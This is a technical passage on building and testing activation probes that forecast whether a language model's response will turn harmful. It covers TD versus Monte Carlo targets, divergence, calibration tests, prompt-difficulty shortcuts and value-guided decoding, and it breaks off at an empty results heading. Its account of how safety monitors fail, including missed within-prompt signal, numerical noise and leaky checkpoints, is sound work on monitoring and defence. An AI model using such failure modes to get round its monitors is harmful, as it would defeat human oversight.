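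A target copy holds the target fixed while the probe catches up, but the next copy sets a higher target. In the example, 50 updates bring w to almost twice the copy's weight instead of increasing it 117-fold, but w still grows without bound as the copy is repeatedly replaced. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves convergence for several linear off-policy methods that combine a target copy with limits on the weights and ridge regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared weights.

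The penalty changes the solution as well as how training reaches it. With ηw²/2 added to the loss, w stops growing in the example only if η is above 1. In an ordinary regression on a single prefix with activation 1, a penalty that strong would more than halve the prediction.

Gradient TD methods follow the gradient of a fixed objective, which keeps the weights from diverging. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) names gradient TD and emphatic TD as the two most important solutions to the triad for estimating a policy's value. The original gradient TD method is slow. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a corrected version, TDC, is nearly as fast as ordinary TD, and extends TDC's convergence proof to targets with λ above 0. Sutton and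 colleagues point out that gradient TD methods have a second step size that needs tuning for each problem.

An older approach by Baird lets the gradient pass through both the prediction and the target. It converges, but to a different solution, as in the earlier example with openings B and C. This bias can be removed by sampling two independent next tokens at each prefix and using one for the error and the other for the gradient. Sampling twice is easy with a language model, but Sutton and colleagues report that Baird's approach often learns slowly.

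Emphatic TD keeps the ordinary update but multiplies it by a weight that accumulates along the trajectory:

F(t) = γ × ρ(t−1) × F(t−1) + 1

where ρ is the importance weight of the step just taken. In the importance-weighting example above, this raises the second state's weight from 0.5 to 9.5, which is enough to make training converge. On a 500-token response with no discount and all ratios equal to 1, F rises from 1 at the first token to 500 at the last, so the probe would fit early prefixes least carefully. When the ratios vary, F contains long products of them, with nothing to damp the noise.

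LSTD cannot diverge, since it solves for the weights directly, but Kolter (2011) warns in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* that its solution can be arbitrarily bad. His example has two states with true values of 1 and 1.05 and inputs of 1 and 1.051, so a weight close to 1 fits almost perfectly. The process moves to either state with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.99. When half of the training data come from the first state, LSTD predicts 0.998 and 1.049. When 71% do, it predicts about 3.7 and 3.9. At a slightly higher share, the error grows without bound because LSTD divides by G, which is a single number here and passes through zero.

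Kolter's warning also applies to gradient TD methods that converge to the LSTD solution. On complete, equally weighted responses, the derivation above rules out this kind of zero, so LSTD remains a good choice there. Geist and Scherrer (2013) surveyed linear methods in *Off-policy Learning with Eligibility Traces* and found that least-squares methods did best, with ordinary TD(λ) as the alternative when there are too many inputs for least squares.

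### How often divergence happened in practice

In the largest experiment on the triad, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to play 57 Atari games. They tested 336 settings on each game and ran each combination three times. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if any prediction went beyond that limit.

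Without a target copy, standard Q-learning (a method that backs up the maximum) showed soft divergence in 94% of runs with one-step targets and 21% of runs with ten-step targets. Oversampling transitions with large errors raised the rate from 52% to 77%, averaged over the other settings. Target copies made training more stable, and so did methods that correct the tendency of maximum backups to overestimate.

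None of the runs produced infinite values, but predictions often rose above a million and later fell back below 100. Soft divergence was associated with worse play on average, although play was still reasonably good in some runs with values around 1,000, probably because the ranking of the actions was roughly right. A probe that only ranks candidate responses might still work despite the same error, but an alarm with a fixed threshold would not.

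These networks learned their own inputs and changed their policy as they trained, so the percentages do not predict how often a linear probe would diverge. Larger networks had more soft divergence under standard Q-learning, although the researchers had expected more flexible models to diverge less. Good inputs may not prevent divergence either. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* cites work from 2021 in which neural networks still diverged off-policy even after some pre-training of their representations. Nonlinear models can also diverge with on-policy data, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes an example.

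### What a sigmoid changes

A sigmoid keeps every prediction between 0 and 1, so the targets cannot explode. The weights can still grow, and the predictions can still be badly wrong. In the two-prefix example, the cross-entropy update on the first prefix alone becomes

w + 0.1 × (σ(2w) − σ(w))

When w starts at 1, the probe predicts 0.73 at the first prefix. After 1,000 updates it predicts about 0.99, even though the response is always harmless. When w starts at −1, the prediction falls towards 0 instead. The final prediction therefore depends on the starting weight. The difference between target and prediction shrinks in both cases, so the loss does not reveal the problem.

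The sigmoid also removes the guarantee for complete responses, because that guarantee assumed a linear output. Near a solution, each prefix is in effect weighted by 1/(V(1 − V)), which falls from 101 at V = 0.01 to 4 at V = 0.5 as a response goes from looking safe to looking uncertain. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give an example in which TD training of a nonlinear function diverges even on-policy, though they describe the function as contrived.

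Training can still work without the proof. Maystre and colleagues' classifiers trained well with cross-entropy and λ-returns. But a linear output with squared error is safer for a first comparison of targets, because the developer can rule out instability in advance.

### Warning signs

For a linear output and a one-layer probe, the developer can check for divergence most reliably by computing the eigenvalues of the matrix G before training. G must be built with the same prefixes, weights and targets that training will use. Sutton and colleagues explain that the average update is stable exactly when all the eigenvalues have positive real parts. For 4,000 weights, the calculation should take minutes at most.

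Two common causes of growing weights during training are too large a step size and the deadly triad. The first also affects Monte Carlo training. With 4,000 activations of typical size 1, single-example updates become unstable at a step size of about 0.0005. If halving the step size several times only delays the growth, the deadly triad is the more likely cause.

Outputs that keep moving further outside the range from 0 to 1 also suggest divergence, though a linear probe may reasonably output −0.05 or 1.1 on some prefixes. If the probe ends in a sigmoid, the developer should track the score before it is applied, because the probability barely changes when the score rises from 10 to 1,000.

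On complete responses with λ = 0, the developer can also compare the average prediction at the first prefix with the share of harmful responses, weighted as in training. The two must match once training has converged. A gap that keeps growing suggests divergence, but one that shrinks slowly may only mean that information from the verdicts has not yet reached the first prefix.

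## Testing whether a probe estimates value correctly

Suppose 20% of a model's responses are harmful and a probe outputs 0.2 at every prefix. In a 500-token response, the first 499 TD errors (the TD target minus the prediction) are zero, and only the last, which uses the judge's verdict, is nonzero. Yet the probe cannot distinguish a dangerous response from a safe one.

Adding up the squared TD errors does not reveal the problem either. In the running example, A, B and C have true values of 0.45, 0.8 and 0.1. A probe that outputs 0.45 at all three prefixes has an expected total of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, the same total calculated earlier for a perfect forecaster (0.1225 + 0.125). A developer who chooses the probe with the lowest TD error could therefore choose a useless one.

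### Fresh continuations as ground truth

The most direct test compares the probe's predictions with what the model does. The developer cuts off responses to held-out prompts at several points, samples M new continuations from each prefix, and has a judge score them. If the probe is calibrated, about 30% of the continuations from prefixes where it predicts 0.3 will be judged harmful. The same judge normally also supplied the training labels, so the test does not detect the judge's errors.

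Calibration is not enough, because the probe that always outputs 0.2 is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, also rewards a probe for separating dangerous prefixes from safe ones. At a prefix with true value V, a prediction v has an expected Brier score of

(v − V)² + V(1 − V)

The second term comes from chance, so no probe can remove it. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that the value function has the lowest possible Brier score at every step. After openings B and C, the perfect forecaster scores 0.125 and the constant probe scores 0.2475, so the Brier score distinguishes two probes that have the same total TD error.

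*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) shows how misleading AUROC can be here. In 201 runs of an agent benchmark, a language model stated its confidence of success at every step, nearly always between 0.90 and 1.00. Rescaling these confidences to match the actual success rate changed the AUROC by only 0.01, but it improved another measure that rewards correct probabilities, the log score, by 5.67. Even then, the forecasts were only 0.008 better than a constant equal to the average success rate. Every test of a safety probe should compare it with such a constant.

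Calibration can also differ between kinds of text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a probe that was calibrated overall on held-out problems, but notes that its calibration could still differ for particular types of failure, because incorrect solutions were a minority. The developer of a safety probe should check calibration separately for each harm category and each position in the response.

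The observed share p of harmful continuations is a noisy estimate of the true probability V. With M continuations, this noise adds V(1 − V)/M on average to the squared gap between the probe's prediction and p. With V = 0.2 and M = 16, it adds 0.01, as much as a probe error of 0.1 would. Subtracting p(1 − p)/(M − 1) from the squared gap removes this excess on average.

The continuations also need the same length limit as the deployed model. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) cut off solutions to mathematics problems at various points and let the model continue for up to 1,024 reasoning tokens. Some solutions seemed to reach a breakthrough partway. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens of the solution, so the apparent breakthrough was the point where the remaining work fitted within 1,024 tokens.

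Excluding responses that hit the length limit would bias the test towards short ones. In one of Raghu and colleagues' datasets, 145 of 308 usable runs reached the step limit, and those runs were three times as long as the completed ones. A safety test can include truncated responses because a harm judge can usually score them as they are.

### Later changes should average zero

From any prefix, the average change in a true value function's prediction is zero. A developer can check this without generating extra continuations by grouping held-out prefixes by the probe's prediction and calculating the average change after one token, after 50 tokens and at the verdict. If predictions near 0.8 fall to 0.7 on average, the probe is overreacting. The developer checks longer gaps because a drift of 0.001 per token is hard to detect after one token but adds up to 0.05 after 50.

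Regressing the change in prediction on the current prediction summarises this in one number, the slope. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) explains that the slope should be zero. A negative slope means that predictions tend to move back from extremes, and a positive one means that they become more extreme. Random noise in the predictions makes the slope negative, because an accidentally high prediction is usually followed by a lower one. Such noise may be harmless measurement error when people report beliefs, but it is a fault in a probe because the monitor acts on the noisy prediction.

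### Movement should match the fall in uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a related test for people's forecasts. They define movement as the sum of squared changes in a forecast and uncertainty as V(1 − V). For correct forecasts, expected movement equals initial minus final uncertainty. The reason is that, for a single step from V to V′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

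(V′ − V)² − [V(1 − V) − V′(1 − V′)] = (2V − 1)(V − V′)

which averages zero whenever V′ averages V. For a complete response, this reduces to the earlier result that movement averages V(1 − V) at the starting prefix. The following table applies this to four probes in the example:

| Predictions at A, B and C | Expected movement | Initial uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.8, 0.1 (correct) | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 1.00 |
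| 0.45, 0.9, 0 (too extreme) | 0.3375 | 0.2475 | 1.36 |
| 0.45, 0.6, 0.3 (too cautious) | 0.1875 | 0.2475 | 0.76 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 (constant) | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 1.00 |

In Augenblick and Rabin's data, people forecasting geopolitical events had a ratio of about 1.2. To test whether a deviation is more than chance, Augenblick and Rabin divide the average excess movement by its standard error. They recommend this test only if the total movement in the data is at least 3. For a safety probe, the standard error should be computed with all responses to the same prompt in one cluster.

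The test is very sensitive to jitter between tokens. Independent noise with standard deviation σ adds 2σ² to the expected movement at each step. With σ = 0.02, this adds 0.4 over 500 tokens, more than the largest possible initial uncertainty of 0.25.

However, the test cannot detect missing information. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a forecaster who ignores a signal still satisfies the equality, which is why the constant probe has a ratio of 1. The test also misses any bias in how predictions move from V = 0.5, because the factor 2V − 1 is zero there.

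These checks are unreliable for comparing training targets on the training data, because an inaccurate probe can pass them. When linear TD training with λ = 0 has converged without a penalty on the weights, the TD errors sum to zero, and so do the TD errors multiplied by the predictions. On the training data, the regression slope is then exactly zero and movement exactly matches the fall in uncertainty, however inaccurate the probe is. Monte Carlo training gives a similar guarantee for the gap between predictions and outcomes. The developer therefore has to use held-out prompts, though even there the checks are better for finding faults than for choosing the best target.

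### How prompt difficulty can look like foresight

A probe can pass all of these checks, and have a better Brier score than a constant prediction, by recognising dangerous prompts and ignoring what the model writes. Detecting this requires comparing different responses to the same prompt.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) studies the equivalent problem in AI agents that attempt the same task repeatedly. In its example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, failing once on one and nine times on the other. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but only 0.5 within either task, because all runs of a task have the same score.

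The pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is the share of pairs of one failed and one successful run that come from the same task and the same agent model. It was below 0.0007 in the main datasets for which they report it, so pooled AUROC contained almost no information about whether a predictor could tell two runs of the same task apart. The following results are for 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models on programming tasks:

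| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the task's failure rate | 0.95 | 0.50 |

These predictors use visible features such as message lengths and error messages. To test activations, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained linear probes on two open models that had attempted each of 500 tasks ten times. The probes used the last token's activations after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns, at four layers. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. Only one configuration, with an AUROC of 0.551, was significantly above chance.

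The controls make a faulty experiment an unlikely explanation. No task appeared in both the training and test data. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 when given a feature that encoded the outcome, and scored near chance with random noise or shuffled labels. A baseline using three measures of the run's length so far beat the best activation probe's pooled AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09 at every checkpoint, but its within-task AUROC was about 0.50. For one of the models, the data were enough to rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

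They also found that the choice of checkpoints can leak information about the outcome. One published predictor had an AUROC of 0.63 after 25% of each run, but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered a similar amount of text. Finding the 25% point requires the run's final length, which is unavailable to a monitor during the run and had an AUROC of 0.61 on its own. Fixed checkpoints avoid this leak, but runs that end early are missing from the later ones. When the researchers kept only runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC still rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten.

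Bulut found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. A probe on the first four tokens of a solution had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to a published result. Its AUROC within problems was 0.496, based on 22 problems with 256 solutions each. A second probe, trained after subtracting each problem's average activations, reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems on which the model rarely failed, and in two of them the failed solutions were much shorter than the correct ones.

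Harm may be easier to forecast than failure at programming or mathematics, because a model's first sentence often shows whether it will refuse. But safety probes can also learn to judge the prompt. As described earlier, Lenin and colleagues' monitor had mostly done this.

A probe can correctly use the prompt, since the prompt's risk is part of V. A correct probe can also have a within-prompt AUROC of 0.5. Before the model has written anything, all responses to a prompt share the same prefix, so every correct probe gets 0.5. After openings B and C, a perfect forecaster gets 0.85. Sampling fresh continuations from each prefix shows how much risk differs between responses at that point. If the harm rate after 50 tokens is the same for every response to a prompt, a probe has no difference in risk to detect yet.

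The test needs several responses per prompt, and only prompts with both harmful and harmless responses count. If a prompt produces a harmful response 1% of the time, ten responses have about a 10% chance of including both kinds, and 100 responses have about a 63% chance.

### Temporal-difference training does not remove the shortcut

A probe can learn the shortcut from TD targets, even though each target comes from a later point in the same response. If it outputs each prompt's average harm rate at every prefix, its TD error is zero until the last step. With λ = 0, only the verdicts push it to distinguish between responses, while Monte Carlo labels do so at every prefix from the start of training. After full convergence, both methods can use whatever the activations reveal about the response, so neither has built-in protection against the shortcut.

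The experimental evidence is mixed. Maystre and colleagues found that λ-returns beat Monte Carlo labels on paired solutions to the same problem, where judging the problem's difficulty doesn't help, but they tested this in a fine-tuned model. Xu and colleagues reported forecasts made before the answer began, so those forecasts could only reflect the question.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compared TD targets with outcome labels for predicting whether a robot would succeed. In one dataset, every task had 30 successes and 30 failures, so a predictor that recognised only the task would have an AUROC of 0.5. On tasks absent from training, using TD targets instead of outcome labels raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.68 for a recurrent network, which remembers earlier steps, but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.51 for a network without memory.

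The network without memory is more like a linear probe on a single token. TD targets improved its Brier score on new tasks in five of the six combinations of robot model and benchmark, but lowered its AUROC in all six. The TD versions also used squared error instead of cross-entropy, so the change of target may not explain the whole difference. These results are a good reason to measure both calibration and discrimination, but they do not support the idea that TD targets reliably make a probe use information from the response.

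### Warning time at a fixed false-alarm rate

In practice, a monitor should be judged by how much text separates its alarm from the first harmful sentence. Lowering the threshold makes any probe raise alarms earlier, so probes should be compared at the same false-alarm rate, such as 5% of harmless responses. The developer should set the threshold using the highest score in each response, because a single token above the threshold triggers an alarm. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of harmless 500-token responses would trigger one.

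Detectors have to be compared at the same false-alarm rate to tell which warns earlier. In the *TRACE* results for one dataset, a competing detector called Kelp first flagged harmful responses after a median of 10.8% of the text, compared with 17.0% for TRACE. But TRACE caught 87.0% of harmful responses with a false-alarm rate of 8.1%, while Kelp caught 82.4% with a rate of 6.7%. Because the false-alarm rates differ, we can't tell from these figures which detector would warn earlier if they were equal.

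The share of harmful responses caught can also be misleading, because it doesn't measure how early the alarms come. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for failing agents in *PrefixGuard*, with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate. Two simple baselines caught 81% to 100% of failures on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the end, with an average lead of 0.03 to 0.12. PrefixGuard caught 56% to 93% of failures, with an average lead of 0.15 to 0.39. A useful report would therefore give the share of harmful responses flagged at least one, three and ten sentences before the harm.

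Prompt difficulty can also inflate warning time, because an alarm at the first token gives the longest possible warning. A prompt-only probe, whose score is fixed at the end of the prompt, shows how much of the warning comes from the prompt alone.

### New prompts, updated models and numerical noise

A probe that passes these tests may still fail on different data. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied a predictor trained with TD in a simulated environment to a real robot. Its AUROC fell to 0.54, and its Brier score was 0.41, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 0.5. Their predictors did generalise to new tasks within the same environment. A safety test should hold out whole harm categories and types of jailbreak as well as individual prompts.

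Updating the language model changes both the activations and the true values, so the developer has to sample fresh continuations from the new model. If the probe still ranks prefixes well, rescaling its output on a few hundred new outcomes may be enough. Otherwise it needs retraining. Some evidence suggests that old responses remain useful for retraining. In TRACE, detectors trained on responses from a different model had F1 scores within 0.055 of the usual result in all six combinations. But F1 measures detection at a threshold, so the probe's value estimates could still be wrong.

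The same model produces slightly different activations when the server uses a different batch size or numerical precision. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested 768 probes on three models under such changes. At the end of the prompt, 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. During generation, 0.12% to 0.15% changed when the two runs had produced the same tokens at the points checked, but 12.9% changed when their tokens differed. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size made a quarter of runs diverge by the 20th token.

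Khatri's probes classified the prompt, for instance as spam, so the correct answer did not depend on what the model wrote next. A value estimate should change when the text does, so to isolate numerical noise, the developer should run the same stored tokens under each configuration and count how many individual verdicts change. Khatri found that overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because changes in opposite directions cancel.

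### A fair comparison of training targets

A comparison that isolates the effect of the target would use one frozen model, one layer, one set of stored activations and one judge. Repeating it at two or three other layers would show whether the result depends on that choice. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Sample complete responses from the model under its deployed settings, score them with the judge and store the activations at the end of the prompt and of each sentence.
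2. Draw training sets of 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 judged responses, with the same number of responses per prompt in each.
3. For each training set, fit linear probes with λ = 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 1 using LSTD, with equal weight for all prefixes in a response.
4. For each λ, choose the strength of the weight penalty by the Brier score on separate validation prompts.
5. Take 300 test prompts with four responses each, cut the responses off after 1, 3 and 10 sentences, and sample 64 fresh continuations from every prefix, including the bare prompt.
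6. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten different draws of training prompts.

If each step is a sentence and the response has 20 sentences, the verdict's weight in the target at the prompt is about 0.000001 for λ = 0.5, 0.12 for λ = 0.9 and 0.82 for λ = 0.99. The five settings therefore range from almost pure bootstrapping to pure Monte Carlo. LSTD has no random starting point, so the repeated draws replace training seeds. A developer who uses gradient descent instead should also vary the seed and check that every version has converged.

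The test set requires about 250,000 continuations if all responses have more than ten sentences. Many test prompts should lead to harm only some of the time. The developer can find these prompts with a pilot sample, which should not be part of the test. If some responses end before the tenth sentence, the developer should also report results for earlier positions using only the responses that reach it.

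The main measure should be the squared difference between the prediction and the observed harm rate, computed separately at each position. On average, sampling noise adds the same amount to this measure for every probe, so differences between probes need no correction. Within-prompt AUROC, calibration, excess movement and warning time would help explain any differences. The comparison should include a constant prediction and a prompt-only probe alongside the five versions.

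The developer should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts, keeping each prompt's responses and continuations together, and compare the values of λ on the same resampled prompts. Before making any claim about the best λ, the developer should select it on the validation prompts, because the lowest of five test errors will be partly luck.

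## Using value estimates to steer generation

A monitor can use a value estimate to stop a response, but a system can also use it to choose what the model writes next. This technique, value-guided decoding, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and repeats three steps until the response ends:

1. The language model proposes several candidates for the next piece of text, either single tokens or longer blocks.
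2. The probe estimates the value of the prefix after each candidate.
3. The system reweights the candidates so that risky ones become less likely, filters out those above a limit, or picks the one with the lowest value.

Jao and Lampinen's audits use the same procedure in reverse, since they keep the conversations with the highest predicted harm.

### The reweighting rule

Suppose the model gives token y the probability π(y), and V(y) is the value of the prefix after that token. The system wants a new distribution q with lower expected harm that stays close to π. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

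KL(q‖π) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/π(y))

which is 0 when q equals π and grows as q moves away from it. The trade-off is then to minimise

Σ q(y)V(y) + (1/β) KL(q‖π)

where a larger β puts more emphasis on avoiding harm. Moving V inside the logarithm gives

(1/β) Σ q(y) log[ q(y) / (π(y)e^(−βV(y))) ]

Let Z be the sum of π(y)e^(−βV(y)) over all tokens. Dividing each product by Z gives a probability distribution, q\*, and the expression becomes (1/β)[KL(q‖q\*) − log Z]. Since Z does not depend on q, the minimum is at q = q\*:

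q\*(y) = π(y)e^(−βV(y)) / Z

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, prove that this is the unique solution. In the running example, prompt A leads to opening B (value 0.8) or C (value 0.1) with equal probability. If we treat each opening as a single token, the rule gives:

| β | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected harm | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
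| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

The odds of B against C shrink to e^(−0.7β) times their original value, where 0.7 is the difference between the two values. If the probe overestimated both values by 0.1, the result would be the same.

Other methods use the values differently. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, describe two of them, ARGS and CARDS. ARGS takes the most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest π(y) − wV(y), where w is a constant. CARDS draws a token and accepts it with probability

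min(1, e^((τ − V(y))/b))

so it always accepts tokens with values up to the limit τ. With b = 0.1, it accepts a token that is 0.1 above the limit 37% of the time, and one that is 0.3 above it 5% of the time. The limit becomes stricter as the response goes on.

### How the first methods learned V

FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier on partial texts to predict a property of the finished text, using observed outcomes as labels. Mudgal and colleagues show that this procedure estimates the value function used in the reweighting rule if the training responses come from the model to be steered.

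Reward-augmented decoding also copies the final label to every prefix but gives later prefixes more weight (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024, *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*). The weight is proportional to prefix length, so in a 500-token text the last prefix counts 500 times as much as the first. This makes training easier because labels are less noisy for later prefixes, but early prefixes, where steering could change the most, have little influence on the fit.

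Mudgal and colleagues trained value functions in two ways. CD-FUDGE uses observed outcomes, and CD-Q uses bootstrapped targets. CD-Q's target is the average prediction over all possible next tokens,

Σ π(y | s)V(s + y)

with the gradient blocked. At prompt A, this gives 0.45 every time if the predictions at B and C are correct, whereas the ordinary TD target is either 0.8 or 0.1. The averaging removes the noise from sampling the next token. However, it relies on predictions for many tokens that never appear in the training data, and this mismatch can make bootstrapped training diverge. Mudgal and colleagues note that a simple modification provably converges.

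The first test compared CD-Q and CD-FUDGE on a task unrelated to safety, making a chatbot's replies longer. When the value functions reweighted single tokens, both versions had a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than three methods that fine-tune the model. When the value functions were used to choose between blocks of several tokens, CD-Q did far better than CD-FUDGE. With six candidates per block, CD-Q matched the result of sampling 50 complete replies and keeping the longest.

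Mudgal and colleagues suspect that CD-FUDGE did worse because its predictions were noisier. They saw this noise even on complete replies, whose length is already known. This may be because the same weights also had to fit noisy labels at all the earlier prefixes.

Bootstrapping had no such advantage when the goal was to make replies more helpful and harmless. With either version, choosing between blocks helped substantially but reweighting single tokens helped little. Mudgal and colleagues also used the value functions to predict which of two complete replies people preferred. CD-Q was right on 63.1% of test pairs and CD-FUDGE on 62.9%, a negligible difference with 1,500 pairs. A reward model trained directly on such preferences reached 70.9%.

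In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) sample responses from a frozen language model, score them with a reward model and train a separate network to estimate values, using λ-returns as targets. To reduce computation, the system computes values only for the k most probable tokens and uses their average for all the others. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred their summaries to FUDGE's in 59.7% of comparisons. But they trained FUDGE directly on a labelled dataset instead of on the reward model's scores, so the result does not isolate the effect of the λ-return.

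*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) later compared Value Augmented Sampling with FUDGE, training both on the steered model's own responses. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the steered responses to the original model's 68.5% of the time for Value Augmented Sampling and 64.9% for FUDGE. With 300 test prompts, each percentage has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the difference could be chance. In a block-by-block search, the average reward on dialogue was about 2.7 for both methods. On summarisation, it was 4.15 for Value Augmented Sampling and 4.05 for FUDGE.

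Liu and colleagues' own method uses outcome labels from four sampled responses per prompt. Even before the retraining it is named for, it scored 2.8 on dialogue and 4.25 on summarisation, slightly higher than both earlier methods. Collecting more outcomes therefore seems to have helped at least as much as bootstrapping. All of these value functions were separate language models, mostly with a billion or more parameters, so the results may not apply to a linear probe on frozen activations.

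### What it costs to score a candidate

A probe used as a monitor adds little compute because the language model has already computed the activations. Steering requires more because the model must process each candidate token before the probe can score it. Scoring 40 candidates takes 40 one-token passes, although the system can run them in parallel.

Troshin and colleagues describe a faster alternative for separate reward models, which predicts the scores of all next tokens from the current prefix:

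score(y) = w · h + h · W e(y)

Here h is the vector for the current prefix, e(y) is a stored vector for token y, and W is a learned matrix. The first term scores the prefix and the second predicts how token y would change that score. A model of this form, trained to imitate the slower one, reduced toxicity and controlled sentiment about as well with one call per generated token.

For a probe on 4,000 activations, W would have up to 16 million entries, so this version would need much more training data than an ordinary linear probe. It also cannot represent every way a token's effect depends on the preceding text. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a long list of first and last names in which only certain combinations are allowed.

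### Filtering out risky tokens

Reweighting changes the probabilities even when every candidate is fairly safe. If two equally likely tokens have values of 0.05 and 0.10, the rule with β = 10 changes their probabilities to 0.62 and 0.38. Einbinder and colleagues argue that such changes can make a response less helpful or coherent for no good reason. Their method, value-filtered decoding, intervenes only when a token's value is above a limit h. It samples from

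π_h(y) = π(y) / Z if V(y) ≤ h, and 0 otherwise

where Z is now the total probability of the permitted tokens. Among all distributions that use only permitted tokens, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original.

The system draws one token and keeps it if its estimated value is within the limit. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and takes the first acceptable one. If none qualifies, it uses the token with the lowest estimated value.

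The value estimates come from a three-layer probe that reads the language model's hidden states. Einbinder and colleagues trained it on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 responses each, giving every token in a response the judge's label for that response. They gave unsafe responses more weight in the loss because they were rare. This weighting makes the output a poor estimate of the actual probability, with an average calibration error between 0.13 and 0.20.

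The loss also penalised changes in the score between neighbouring tokens. Since the gradient passes through both scores, the penalty pulls the values of B and C towards the value of A, as in the earlier example where training does not hold the TD target fixed. This makes the scores steadier but shrinks the score differences that distinguish the candidates.

If the values are exact, filtering can never increase expected harm. The proof works backwards from the end of the response. Let V_h(s) be the expected harm from prefix s when the filter stays on. For a finished response, V_h and V both equal the judge's score. Now suppose that V_h is at most V at all permitted prefixes one step later. Then

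V_h(s) = average of V_h(s + y) over permitted tokens

≤ average of V(s + y) over permitted tokens

≤ average of V(s + y) over all tokens = V(s)

The second inequality holds because the filter removes the tokens with the highest values, which can only lower the average.

With a yes-or-no judge, a filter using exact values would block every response the judge considers harmful. After the last token, V equals the verdict, so any limit below 1 excludes every token that would complete a harmful response. Once a prefix is within the limit, there is always an allowed next token, because the values one step later average to the current value and at least one of them must be no higher. When a real filter lets harmful responses through, the main causes are therefore likely to be errors in the probe and the limited number of candidates.

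### Limiting needless interventions

An intervention is needless if the original response would have been harmless. Einbinder and colleagues bound how often needless interventions happen by using an inequality for random processes whose expected change is zero, though a shorter argument gives the same result.

Consider the first moment when V rises above h. From there, the response turns out harmful with probability greater than h, so the odds of a harmless ending are at most (1 − h)/h. The probability of crossing the limit and ending in harm cannot exceed V at the prompt, V(0). The probability of crossing it and ending harmlessly is therefore at most V(0)(1 − h)/h. Dividing by the share of responses that are harmless, 1 − V(0), gives

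needless interventions ≤ (1 − h)/h × V(0)/(1 − V(0))

as a share of harmless responses. For prompt A and a limit of 0.7, the bound is 0.43 × 0.82 = 0.35. The true share is 0.18, because 10 of the 55 harmless responses in every 100 begin with B.

For a whole set of prompts, the overall harm rate replaces V(0). If 16% of responses are harmful and the limit is 0.8, the filter changes at most 4.8% of harmless responses. With a limit of 0.5, it changes at most 19%.

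The argument fails when a probe only estimates V. Jitter alone can push the highest of 500 scores above the limit, and a probe that underestimates risk will intervene too rarely. Einbinder and colleagues solve this with conformal calibration, which chooses the limit from held-out data:

1. Sample responses from the original model and keep those that the judge calls harmless.
2. Record the highest estimated value in each.
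3. Choose the lowest limit that no more than a certain number of these responses exceed.

With n harmless calibration responses and a target rate of α, the maximum number that steering may change is (n + 1)α, rounded down, minus 1. For n = 860 and α = 0.05, that is 42. The chance of changing a new harmless response is then at most α if it comes from the same distribution as the calibration data.

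This guarantee holds for any probe, even one that outputs random numbers, so it doesn't measure how much harm the filter prevents. A better probe allows a stricter limit for the same α. Since calibration sets the limit on the probe's own scale, adding a constant to all the scores doesn't affect what the filter blocks. The guarantee may fail if users send different kinds of prompts from those used in calibration, or if the language model changes.

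### Results on three datasets

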